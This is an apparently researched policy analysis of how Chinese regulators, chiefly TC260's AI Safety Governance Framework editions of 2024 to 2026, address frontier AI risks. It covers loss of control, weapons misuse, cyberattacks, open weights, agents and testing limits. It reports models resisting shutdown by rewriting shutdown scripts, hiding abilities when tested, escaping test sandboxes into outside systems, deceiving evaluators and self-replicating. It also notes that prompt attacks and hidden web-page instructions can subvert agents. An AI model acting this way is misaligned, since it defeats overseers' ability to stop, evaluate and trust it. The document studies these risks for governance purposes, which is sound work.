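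No national safety requirement for generative AI has a documented origin in a sandbox or trial zone. There is fairly strong evidence that the security assessment and the labelling method originated elsewhere, because both appear in earlier central or committee texts. The evidence is weaker for the pass marks, which local examiners may have influenced in ways that no public document records.

It is too early to expect the new sandboxes to have influenced national standards. Yizhuang admitted its first performer in June 2026, more than a year after the state issued GB/T 45654, so its experience could not have shaped that standard. A fairer test will be the national rules for robots in public places, when the central government writes them. If they require a named safety officer for each robot, or live reporting of its location and condition, they will closely match duties that Yizhuang imposed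 first.

Most of the schemes currently promote industry. Their stated aims are to give companies certainty, shorten approvals and tolerate mistakes. According to Yicai, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, recommends sandboxes partly to lower the cost of regulation for young technologies. The locations also fit the aim of promoting industry. Beijing and Guangzhou are rich cities with strong AI companies, and Chengdu, though far inland, is one of the largest cities in western China. Yizhuang is a partial exception because it attached real safety duties to the permission it gave.

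Regulators have questions that a sandbox could help answer. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster in September that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. A city with several AI developers could offer them a supervised trial of these tests, with the results going to TC260. By comparison, Yizhuang's sandbox reviews a digital performer's content before the show and monitors the performance, while Guangzhou's relies on complaints.

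## How frontier risks entered TC260's safety framework

TC260 has published three editions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, in September 2025 and on 14 September 2026. Each edition lists the risks of AI and proposes technical and management measures against them. The editions are not binding, but they cover frontier risk in far more detail than the standard that companies use for filing.

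### Loss of control, from possibility to incident

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. It describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to "seize control from humans". In its English version, the committee calls this "a risk". The Chinese wording is more tentative, and the China Media Project translated it as "it is not ruled out".

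The technical measure TC260 proposed in 2024 for loss of control is poorly suited to the danger. According to a table at the end of the framework, AI systems in government, critical infrastructure, public safety and health should have efficient emergency controls. A hospital could use such a control to switch off a faulty diagnostic system, but this would not stop a model that had already copied itself to other computers. The measure also does not cover a developer testing a new model in its own laboratory.

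The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) compared the wording of the framework's first two editions. The second describes a scenario in which AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). An expert commentary later posted on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and referred to a scenario of "AI breaking loose".

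*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) cites circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations as examples of how the framework's safety measures also improved. A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and says people should make the final decision at critical stages.

In the third edition, the principle covers agents whose behaviour gets out of control (智能体行为失控). TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

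| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | AI copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Models resist shutdown, hide abilities and break out of tests |
| Evidence | A future possibility | A future possibility | Reported incidents |
| Principle on loss of control | None | Yes | Yes, with agents named as a prominent risk |
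| Main measures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, human final say | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response |

The biggest change in 2026 was that TC260 added "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期) to the flaws of models themselves, in the same group as hallucination. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators or refuse a user's instructions. A box gives three kinds of reported incident:

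- **Resisting shutdown.** Some models received an order to stop but kept working, for instance by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- **Hiding abilities.** Some models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse or covered up what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- **Breaking out.** Models that were trying to improve their test scores used flaws in the test environment to escape it and break into real systems outside.

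A model can resist shutdown without being self-aware or wanting power, simply because stopping would keep it from finishing its task. This makes the risk much easier to study than the one in the 2024 edition, since a laboratory can give a model a task, order it to stop and see what happens. TC260 still lists the longer-term concern, AI escaping human control, among the technology's wider effects.

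In the preface, TC260 says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. The 2024 edition covered self-replication but not recursive self-improvement. TC260 asks for "attention and vigilance" over whether progress will outrun human foresight and control, but the preface does not suggest a point at which a developer should slow down or stop.

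Hidden abilities are a particular problem for regulators who rely on tests. In the self-assessment for filing, companies ask the model questions from their own bank, and the results mean little if the model behaves differently when it notices a test. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told the state broadcaster CCTV News (央视新闻) that the intended approach is to keep changing the content and setting of tests, and to combine companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Changing the tests should make them harder to recognise, but the extra checks would add little if the model could recognise all of them as tests.

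### Weapons of mass destruction

The first edition of the framework, in 2024, already covered AI that greatly reduces the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Sheehan and Singer think the 2025 edition may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably gives it knowledge with both civilian and military uses. In that edition, TC260 described a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to such weapons, and said that terrorists might obtain the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers.

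The exclusion of sensitive weapons data from training, which Sheehan and Singer cite as one of the 2025 edition's countermeasures, was already in the 2024 edition in nearly the same words. The description of the danger developed more between the two editions than this countermeasure did. The exclusion also does little about retrieval, because a model can look up documents that were not in its training data.

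For weapons misuse itself, the 2024 table lists two other measures: cutting features that people might abuse, and tracing what customers ultimately use a system for. A company can take these measures when it runs the model on its own servers, but not once a customer has downloaded it.

TC260's 2026 edition includes a broader commitment, calling in its general principles for active research on "consensus guidelines" (共识性准则) for responding to catastrophic AI risks. It does not give a deadline or define how much harm counts as catastrophic. Four days before the release, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the risks of AI in biology.

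Other parts of the government have given these weapons uneven attention. A November 2025 State Council white paper on arms control called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention AI. AI Safety in China suggested that the government may simply have wanted to highlight a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

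### Cyberattacks by people and by agents

In 2024 TC260's framework treated AI mainly as a tool for human attackers, who could use it to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails. The technical measure it listed against this was protecting the AI model from tampering. That would keep the model reliable but would not protect victims if the model worked as the attacker wanted.

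The 2026 edition lists three risks in a separate section on cybersecurity. First, attackers can launch complex operations with instructions in ordinary language. Second, defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. Third, an agent with a legitimate task may spontaneously form an intention to launch a cyberattack (自发生成网络攻击意图) and carry it out, in severe cases causing large-scale incidents without warning.

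Chinese institutes had tested the first risk. In November 2025 CAICT, MIIT's think tank, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. According to AI Safety in China, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models blocked fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks, which use requests worded to get around safeguards. CAICT rated nine of the models medium risk and two high risk.

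TC260's stronger warning about attacks by agents reflects a real change in what models could do. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions built PACEbench, a test in which models attack networks of several computers with real defences. In results reported in late 2025, none of seven leading models got past the defences, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. By September 2026, TC260 could write in a second box that advanced models had repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

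The framework's section on cyberattacks may also reflect fear of American models. The day before the 2026 edition came out, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. TC260 names neither company in the section, but it notes that uneven AI development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace.

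### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese companies release many of their best models this way, so stricter rules on open weights would affect the country's AI industry much more than a general warning about superintelligence would.

In 2024 TC260 mostly treated openness as a benefit. It recommended sharing AI technology on open-source terms to make China's supply chain more secure. It also noted that flaws in a foundation model can spread to products built on it, but it did not distinguish between open and closed models.

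The 2025 edition was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 added that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer found the countermeasure unsatisfying because it only called for better assessment of how flaws spread. Such an assessment may help a company using an open model in good faith, but it won't stop someone who deliberately removes the safeguards.

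In 2026 TC260 set out the weaknesses of both kinds of model:

| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the safeguards | The developer alone | Anyone who downloads the model can remove, weaken or bypass them |
| Main weaknesses | Opaque rules, hard to audit from outside, no adjustment by users, poor judgement of context | No way to update or repair every copy |

The comparison is fair but incomplete, because some weaknesses are easier for a developer to correct than others. The developer of a closed model can let auditors in or change a rule later, but the developer of an open model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. This matters most for catastrophic misuse, which may require only one altered copy. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, similarly warned that models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards make it easier to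 obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

Some evidence suggests that openness has benefits too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped their restrictions broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, to investigate because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work. Chinese developers have also promoted open models by arguing that security teams can inspect and modify them.

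Beijing does not seem to have decided that the risks outweigh these benefits. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), presumably with stricter treatment for riskier models. Concordia AI concluded that the new AI export controls China introduced in the autumn did not mean the end of open weights.

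### Grading risks and managing agents

The 2024 edition proposed registering AI systems used in specific sectors and those whose "computing and reasoning capacities" exceeded a certain threshold, which TC260 did not set. In 2025 TC260 added a more detailed grading scheme, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes. The grade depends on where and how widely people use the system and how intelligent it is. The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.

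TC260 kept the three factors in 2026 and included an appendix on grading principles. The scheme lets a regulator treat the same model differently depending on its use. A model would presumably get a low grade as a chatbot summarising invoices for one company, and a much higher grade if it controlled equipment across a power grid.

The grading scheme works less well for frontier risk. When a developer releases an open model, nobody yet knows two of the three factors, where people will use it and how widely. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if only one person uses it. The third factor, level of intelligence, comes closest to measuring this danger, but general intelligence differs from the ability to help with weapons. A grading standard for frontier risk would therefore need tests for specific dangerous capabilities.

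The 2026 edition also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, by far the longest of its three. The main text divides those risks into four groups:

1. **Identity and permissions.** An attacker steals an agent's credentials, or the company gives the agent more access than it needs.
2. **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands its task, strays from it or lets an attacker change its goal.
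3. **Tools.** The tools and services that the agent calls on may be faulty, or an attacker may have taken them over.
4. **Memory.** The agent stores something false or sensitive, which later leads to a bad decision or a leak.

These risks can combine. A false instruction on a web page could enter an agent's memory, change its goal and lead it to misuse a payment tool that it should never have had access to. Limiting permissions would help even if every other safeguard failed. Most of the four groups of risks involve attackers or poor design, which cybersecurity engineers already know how to work on. A model that deceives its evaluators is a different problem because it may use permissions that everyone considered safe.

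Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told the state broadcaster that the attention to agents and robots signalled a "structural shift", according to interview excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). An agent's online actions can now affect the physical world, whereas earlier rules mostly dealt with information moving from the physical world to the online one.

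### Where the warnings came from

TC260 published the first edition in its own name. The emergency response team CNCERT organised the second with AI institutions, research institutes and companies, according to the CAC notice that Geopolitechs translated. Sheehan and Singer report that the second edition's acknowledgements include influential technical organisations close to the government, leading laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The CAC's announcement of the third edition names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. The regulator's staff were therefore visibly involved in the edition with the strongest language on loss of control, which makes it harder to dismiss as the private opinion of academics.

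No public record shows who proposed a particular clause, but some of the framework's ideas appeared elsewhere first. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report on frontier AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributions from about 40 Chinese and foreign experts. They called for shared early warning, international consensus on uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival, and emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment.

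Ten months later, TC260 called for consensus guidelines on catastrophic risks, early warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China had suggested that the expert report might influence the CAC, and the similarity makes this plausible. But early warning and emergency response are standard ideas in cybersecurity, and TC260 had already recommended an emergency mechanism in 2024, so the similarity does not prove influence. The principles in the 2026 edition also omit the experts' boldest proposal, which was to suspend experiments or halt deployment.

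Chinese scientists had other ways to bring frontier risk to officials' attention. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese AI experts founded, as a pivotal development for frontier AI governance in China. The scientists and the committee also overlap somewhat, since the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory now chairs TC260's AI safety working group.

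The evidence in the 2026 boxes came from published reports and tests. TC260 cites "relevant industry reports" (业界相关报道) for the three kinds of incident in the first box, without naming a company or a study. The third kind closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. A United Nations scientific panel reviewed that case a week after the framework came out and, according to a report on the portal Sina, found that the agent had broken out of isolation during a cybersecurity exercise, deceived evaluators and tried to hide its cheating.

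Much of the research behind these warnings was probably foreign. CAICT's 2025 report noted that evaluations abroad tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values. A foreign body, Britain's AI Security Institute, also ran the test in which Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot, bypassed the sandbox in August 2026.

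TC260 does not trace any of the incidents in the first box to a Chinese pilot. We would expect this if frontier risks enter Chinese policy through experts and committees. A city trial of robot performers would have been very unlikely to reveal that a language model hides its abilities, and the laboratories that can test for this do not need a city's permission.

In public documents, TC260 raised the risk of losing control of AI first, and the central leadership then gave it political weight. TC260 wrote about AI seizing control in 2024 and made preventing loss of control a principle in 2025. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and two months later TC260 used almost the same words in its principle. Xi or his advisers may have been thinking about the subject long before then.

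### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

 

Not every official body considers loss of control urgent. In its November 2025 report, CAICT proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China summarised the results:

| Priority | Kind of risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe risks that already appear in current systems | High severity and likelihood |
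| Medium | Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, but high likelihood and mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in human-level AI | Very high severity, but low near-term likelihood and immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or risks of limited scope | Little present threat |

CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. But its method partly double-counts immature technology, which is a large part of why loss of control seemed unlikely in the near term. It also gives little weight to the time needed to prepare. If reliable controls take years to develop, starting only once the risk is likely would be too late.

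The ranking concerned AI more advanced than the models that escaped their tests, so the incidents of 2026 do not directly refute it. But under CAICT's criteria, severe misbehaviour that already appears in current systems belongs in the top group. In a report dated January 2026, CAICT called for a "dynamic" view of AI safety because fast technical progress creates new risks, but it has not announced a new ranking for loss of control.

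### Preview, diplomacy or expert opinion?

Sheehan and Singer read the 2025 edition mainly as a guide to upcoming standards. TC260 published a plan for standards four months after the first edition, and ten days after the second it asked organisations to help draft a grading standard. Sheehan and Singer also cite the labelling standard, but this is weaker evidence because TC260 had published the labelling method in 2023, before the framework existed.

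The record on frontier risk is more mixed. TC260's emergency response guide came out a week after the framework's 2025 edition but did not cover loss of control. The mandatory standard on agents won approval as a project two months before the 2026 edition, so the committee did not wait for that edition before starting work. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports from November, describes planned standards that respond partly to fears of AI escaping human control, but gives no timetable.

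Others see the framework as a message to foreign governments. TC260 publishes each edition in English as well as Chinese, and wrote the first to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. In China Daily (2025), an expert named Hong presented the second as "a China solution" in line with international norms. The third came out shortly before Xi met President Trump in Washington. On the same day, China's foreign ministry rebuked Anthropic's chief executive over an essay on AI risk, according to Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026). *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that the ministry dismissed calls to slow down as "fearmongering". Beijing evidently wanted to reject an American proposal without denying the risk behind it.

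However, the timing of the framework's releases is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose. All three editions came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event. Sheehan and Singer note that in 2025 the government presented a different AI initiative at the UN General Assembly a week later. They conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, and that it shows other countries a Chinese approach but is not meant to prepare for a specific agreement.

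The most sceptical view is that the framework is expert opinion with little force. Sheehan and Singer think that Beijing gives development more weight than risk, and that binding AI rules will still mainly serve to control political content. But they also see a real attempt to anticipate large-scale dangers, and suggest that the Party has its own reason to worry, since AI that escaped human control would also escape Party control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the inclusion of existential risks one of the most important changes in 2025, because it brought them into policy consideration.

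The sceptical view was stronger in 2024, when TC260 matched the risk of a machine takeover with emergency switches in hospitals and government offices. By 2026 the regulator's staff had helped write the warnings and Xi had endorsed their central aim. Binding standards on agents are now more likely, because companies and officials can already see agents fail. These changes are weaker evidence that binding standards will follow for weapons misuse or self-improvement, where a standard would have to restrict what developers may build or release before anyone has seen the harm.

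## How far frontier-risk warnings have become obligations

The CAC, TC260 and Xi Jinping have all warned about losing control of AI, but few legal duties for developers have followed. No published national rule expressly requires a company to test whether a new model can help with weapons or resist shutdown, or to hold back a model that fails. Several existing instruments could be extended into such a rule.

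| Route | Who has to act | Legal force today | Frontier risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Companies, universities, research institutes | Binding, on trial | Depends on what reviewers check |
| Emergency response guide, September 2025 | Providers of generative AI | Advice | Brief mentions of cyberattacks |
| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, February 2026 | Nobody | None of its own | Deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse |
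| MIIT-led safety benchmark, begun July 2026 | Nobody yet | None yet | None among its published dimensions |
| Company commitments, 2024–2026 | Companies that signed | Voluntary | General wording on misuse |
| CAC statements, September 2026 | Nobody | None | Loss of control, AI in biology |
| Proposed export controls, October 2026 | Exporters | Advance registration for some exports; the rest is not final | Tools for cyberattacks |

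### Ethics review before a project starts

The trial ethics review measures, which MIIT and nine other bodies issued on 2 April 2026, apply earlier than any other binding rule. They require an AI ethics committee to review a project before it proceeds. Filing, by contrast, comes just before a public launch and does not apply to a model that a company uses only in-house. A dangerous model could do damage while its developer is still testing it, so early review fills a gap, at least on paper.

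Certain high-risk projects need a second round of review by experts. AI Safety in China found the final text slightly stricter than the draft. The draft had asked institutions to set up committees only "where conditions permit", and MIIT removed that phrase. An outside service centre may carry out either round of review for an institution, but not both for the same activity.

It is unclear how far the ethics review measures will address frontier risks. A committee that asks only about bias and consent will miss a model that can help design a pathogen. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a committee that reviews a project once, at the start, would have to assess the plan without knowing the model's capabilities. CAICT and CESI, the two institutes under MIIT, plan standards on ethics risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills, which will probably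 matter more than the measures themselves.

### Emergency plans, benchmarks and official warnings

In February 2025 the central authorities listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in the national emergency plan. Two months later Xi told the Politburo that China should set up systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take the listing as a sign that officials are seriously considering catastrophic risks.

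TC260's emergency response guide of September 2025 is more modest. Its examples of the two most severe incident levels are large-scale misinformation that threatens national security and a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Under the guide, companies should form response teams, hold drills and monitor their models' inputs and outputs. In an emergency, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model. Neither step affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

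TC260 had come closer to putting frontier risk into the filing process in February 2024, when it told providers in its technical document TC260-003 to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues cite this passage as a precedent for future rules. But the national standards that followed in 2025 covered only current harms, as AI Safety in China noted when they came out. TC260 apparently dropped the warning when it turned the technical document into a national standard.

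CAICT, an institute under MIIT, added a frontier safety category to its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026, covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the benchmark's risks, and its first results were about agents that run on users' devices, according to AI Safety in China.

In July the MIIT-led National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began recruiting companies and experts for a separate benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654 has the same number of each, so the centre is probably building a common test for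 the risks already listed in that standard. That would make companies' scores comparable, but it would add no tests for risks from weapons or loss of control.

In September 2026, the CAC itself warned about loss of control and the risks of AI in biology, as AI Safety in China (2026) reported. The CAC runs filing and could have its examiners ask about both risks without a new law, but it has not announced that they do. The same month, State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

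It is also unclear what the leadership means by loss of control. Xi made his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI in a speech in Shanghai in July. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* were unsure whether China's leaders share the international AI safety community's concern about alignment, or whether a model's aims match what people want.

### Courts and export controls

Two other bodies of law could affect developers sooner. In an opinion on AI cases, the Supreme People's Court treats providers of generative AI software as liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026), the official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe compared with its users. A company that skipped a well-known test for dangerous behaviour might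 therefore find it hard to deny fault. But courts act after the harm, and damages do little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway.

In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the controls would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that discover vulnerabilities. This is the closest thing to a hard limit on a dangerous capability, but it would only limit who abroad can obtain the capability. Developers could still build it and use it in China.

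### From OpenClaw to a standards plan

Agents are the one area where warnings have turned into regulatory work quickly. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that operates a person's device to do things like send emails and watch flight prices. It became a craze in China in early 2026, and local governments planned subsidised offices and start-up grants for people building on it, the news site Domino Theory reported. The central authorities were more worried:

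- **5 February:** MIIT's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions.
- **Mid-March:** The emergency response team CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and that it might misunderstand its user and delete emails or production data. Regulators also restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies.
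- **A week later:** The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users, which drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.
- **By April:** TC260 had drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing the agent.
- **Spring:** TC260 published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years.
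- **July:** The Standardization Administration approved the project for a mandatory standard on agents.

Five months passed between the first warning and the project's approval. OpenClaw was not the only cause, since 13 Chinese companies had signed commitments on agent safety in early February and a national standard on agent security was already in preparation. Apart from the restrictions on state bodies, most of these steps produced advice or plans, and agent developers will have no new mandatory standard to meet until TC260 finishes writing it.

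Most of the 11 threats are ordinary operational problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. But TC260 also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for people to intervene. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes the emerging rules for agents as a way to put the principle on loss of control into practice, with users keeping the authority to decide. A standard prompted by an agent deleting somebody's emails could therefore also make more capable agents easier to stop.

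There has been no comparable progress on weapons misuse. TC260 warned providers about biological and chemical weapons in February 2024, two years before the OpenClaw warnings, but it has not announced a standard that would require developers to test whether their models can help with such weapons.

### Why rare failures are hard to learn from

One explanation is that Chinese regulators work by trial and error, which requires failures to be frequent, visible and recoverable. OpenClaw's failures were, because many people used it, they noticed when it went wrong, and most could restore a file or uninstall the program. Officials could issue a warning, watch what happened and improve the guidance. By contrast, a model might help someone make a pathogen only once, in private, and with irreversible consequences.

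Testing in advance helps only partly, because it can miss rare failures. If a dangerous failure occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, the chance of missing it in 1,000 tests is about 90% (0.9999^1000).

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 runs | Practically zero | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | About 300 |
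| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | About 3 million |

Tests will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, but if people run the model a million times, they should expect about 100 such failures. Regulators learn from those cases when the model deletes emails, but when the failure involves weapons, the first case may already be a catastrophe. A determined attacker can also keep trying, and at the same failure rate, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting past the safeguards at least once.

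GB/T 45654 requires people to judge at least 1,000 answers, which is enough to tell whether a model is near the 90% pass mark but far too few to detect failures this rare. Skilled testers can do better than the table suggests by targeting a model's weak points, but they can do much worse if the model recognises that it is being tested.

The explanation fits OpenClaw and AI companions, but some warning signs of loss of control are not rare. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of test runs without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. At the 40% rate, a test of ten runs would have less than a 1% chance of missing the behaviour.

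Other Chinese researchers have found equally common problems. AI Safety in China reported that the Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, and more than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. Researchers from a Beijing university and China Mobile gave agents tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten models tested misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. An agent that expected to be shut down might falsify logs and hide errors to keep running. China Mobile also leads the drafting of the mandatory agent standard, so the drafters have ready access to this evidence.

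These failures are frequent, visible to the tester and harmless inside a laboratory. Regulators could learn from them by trial and error now, by requiring a shutdown test, seeing how companies pass it and then tightening it. The rarity of disasters therefore explains slow progress towards rules on weapons risks better than it explains slow progress on loss of control.

A failure may not need to harm anyone to get Beijing's attention, since a convincing demonstration seems to have much the same effect as an accident. *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report published by Hürriyet Daily News, describes how the hacking ability of the best models changed official thinking in September 2026. One of its examples is a team of programmers in California who said they had used AI to build a "worm" able to compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging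 app. They did not release it. Weapons misuse is at a further disadvantage in getting official attention, because a researcher who publicly demonstrated that a model could help build a biological weapon would be spreading the knowledge.

### Other explanations for the delay

Beijing's wish for growth may explain why Chinese AI rules are often lenient, but it does not explain why the work on agents moved faster than the work on frontier risks. Qiheng Chen, a fellow at the Asia Society, told Domino Theory that the central government had put more weight on innovation over the past three years and that regulators scrutinise large AI companies more strictly than start-ups. Frontier rules would apply mainly to a few large developers, which regulators already watch most closely. Growth is also at least as strong a reason to regulate agents lightly, because companies are eager to sell them.

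China's distance from the frontier may have mattered more. While Chinese models were well behind American ones, Beijing could wait and see what went wrong elsewhere, but this reason for waiting is weakening. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said in August 2026 that its GLM-5.3 had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Analysts had already told Shen, for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026), that regulation might soon change as the gap closed. If distance was the main cause of the delay, binding rules should appear within a year or two.

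Some obligations may also be secret. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results, and the CAC does not disclose its examiners' questions. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe a possible example from the World AI Conference in July. News agencies had reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, yet the heads of AI laboratories said they were under no pressure to stop releasing weights. Either the laboratories had not been told, the government was divided, or the planned limits were narrower than the reports implied. Private instructions could make models safer, but outsiders could not check whether companies followed them.

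There is less evidence on company influence. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already consider burdensome. Several people argued that American chip export controls make safety worse because laboratories short of computing power test less thoroughly. This may be partly true, but the same companies want the controls lifted. They also failed to stop the agent standard after some participants at TC260's meetings called it premature.

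Graylin's contacts close to the regulators gave a simpler reason, that officials mostly understand *anquan* as security and control of information. Weapons misuse received fairly little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Triolo, reporting from the same conference, was more optimistic and saw a growing network of institutions able to test frontier models. But he found little public evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory has legal authority to make Alibaba or DeepSeek hand over a model before release.

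### What Concordia AI has measured

Concordia AI set a baseline in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, using its monitoring platform, which tests models from China and abroad and gives them a risk index in four areas. Over one year, the highest index rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell, including in cyber offence.

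In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Chinese rules may have contributed to this split. To pass filing, companies already train their models to refuse forbidden requests, and much the same methods work against some kinds of misuse, but the filing tests do not reward a model for letting people shut it down.

By August the risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what Concordia AI called a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so the rise may not be directly comparable with the earlier percentages. The indices are also not probabilities, so a doubled index does not mean a disaster has become twice as likely.

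Concordia AI has a stake in how people respond to its results. It belongs to TC260's AI safety working group and, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote a voluntary framework for managing frontier risks. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and DeepSeek now refers to the framework's red lines. A private organisation's measurement has thus influenced at least one company's policy before any regulator required it.

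### What companies do without a legal duty

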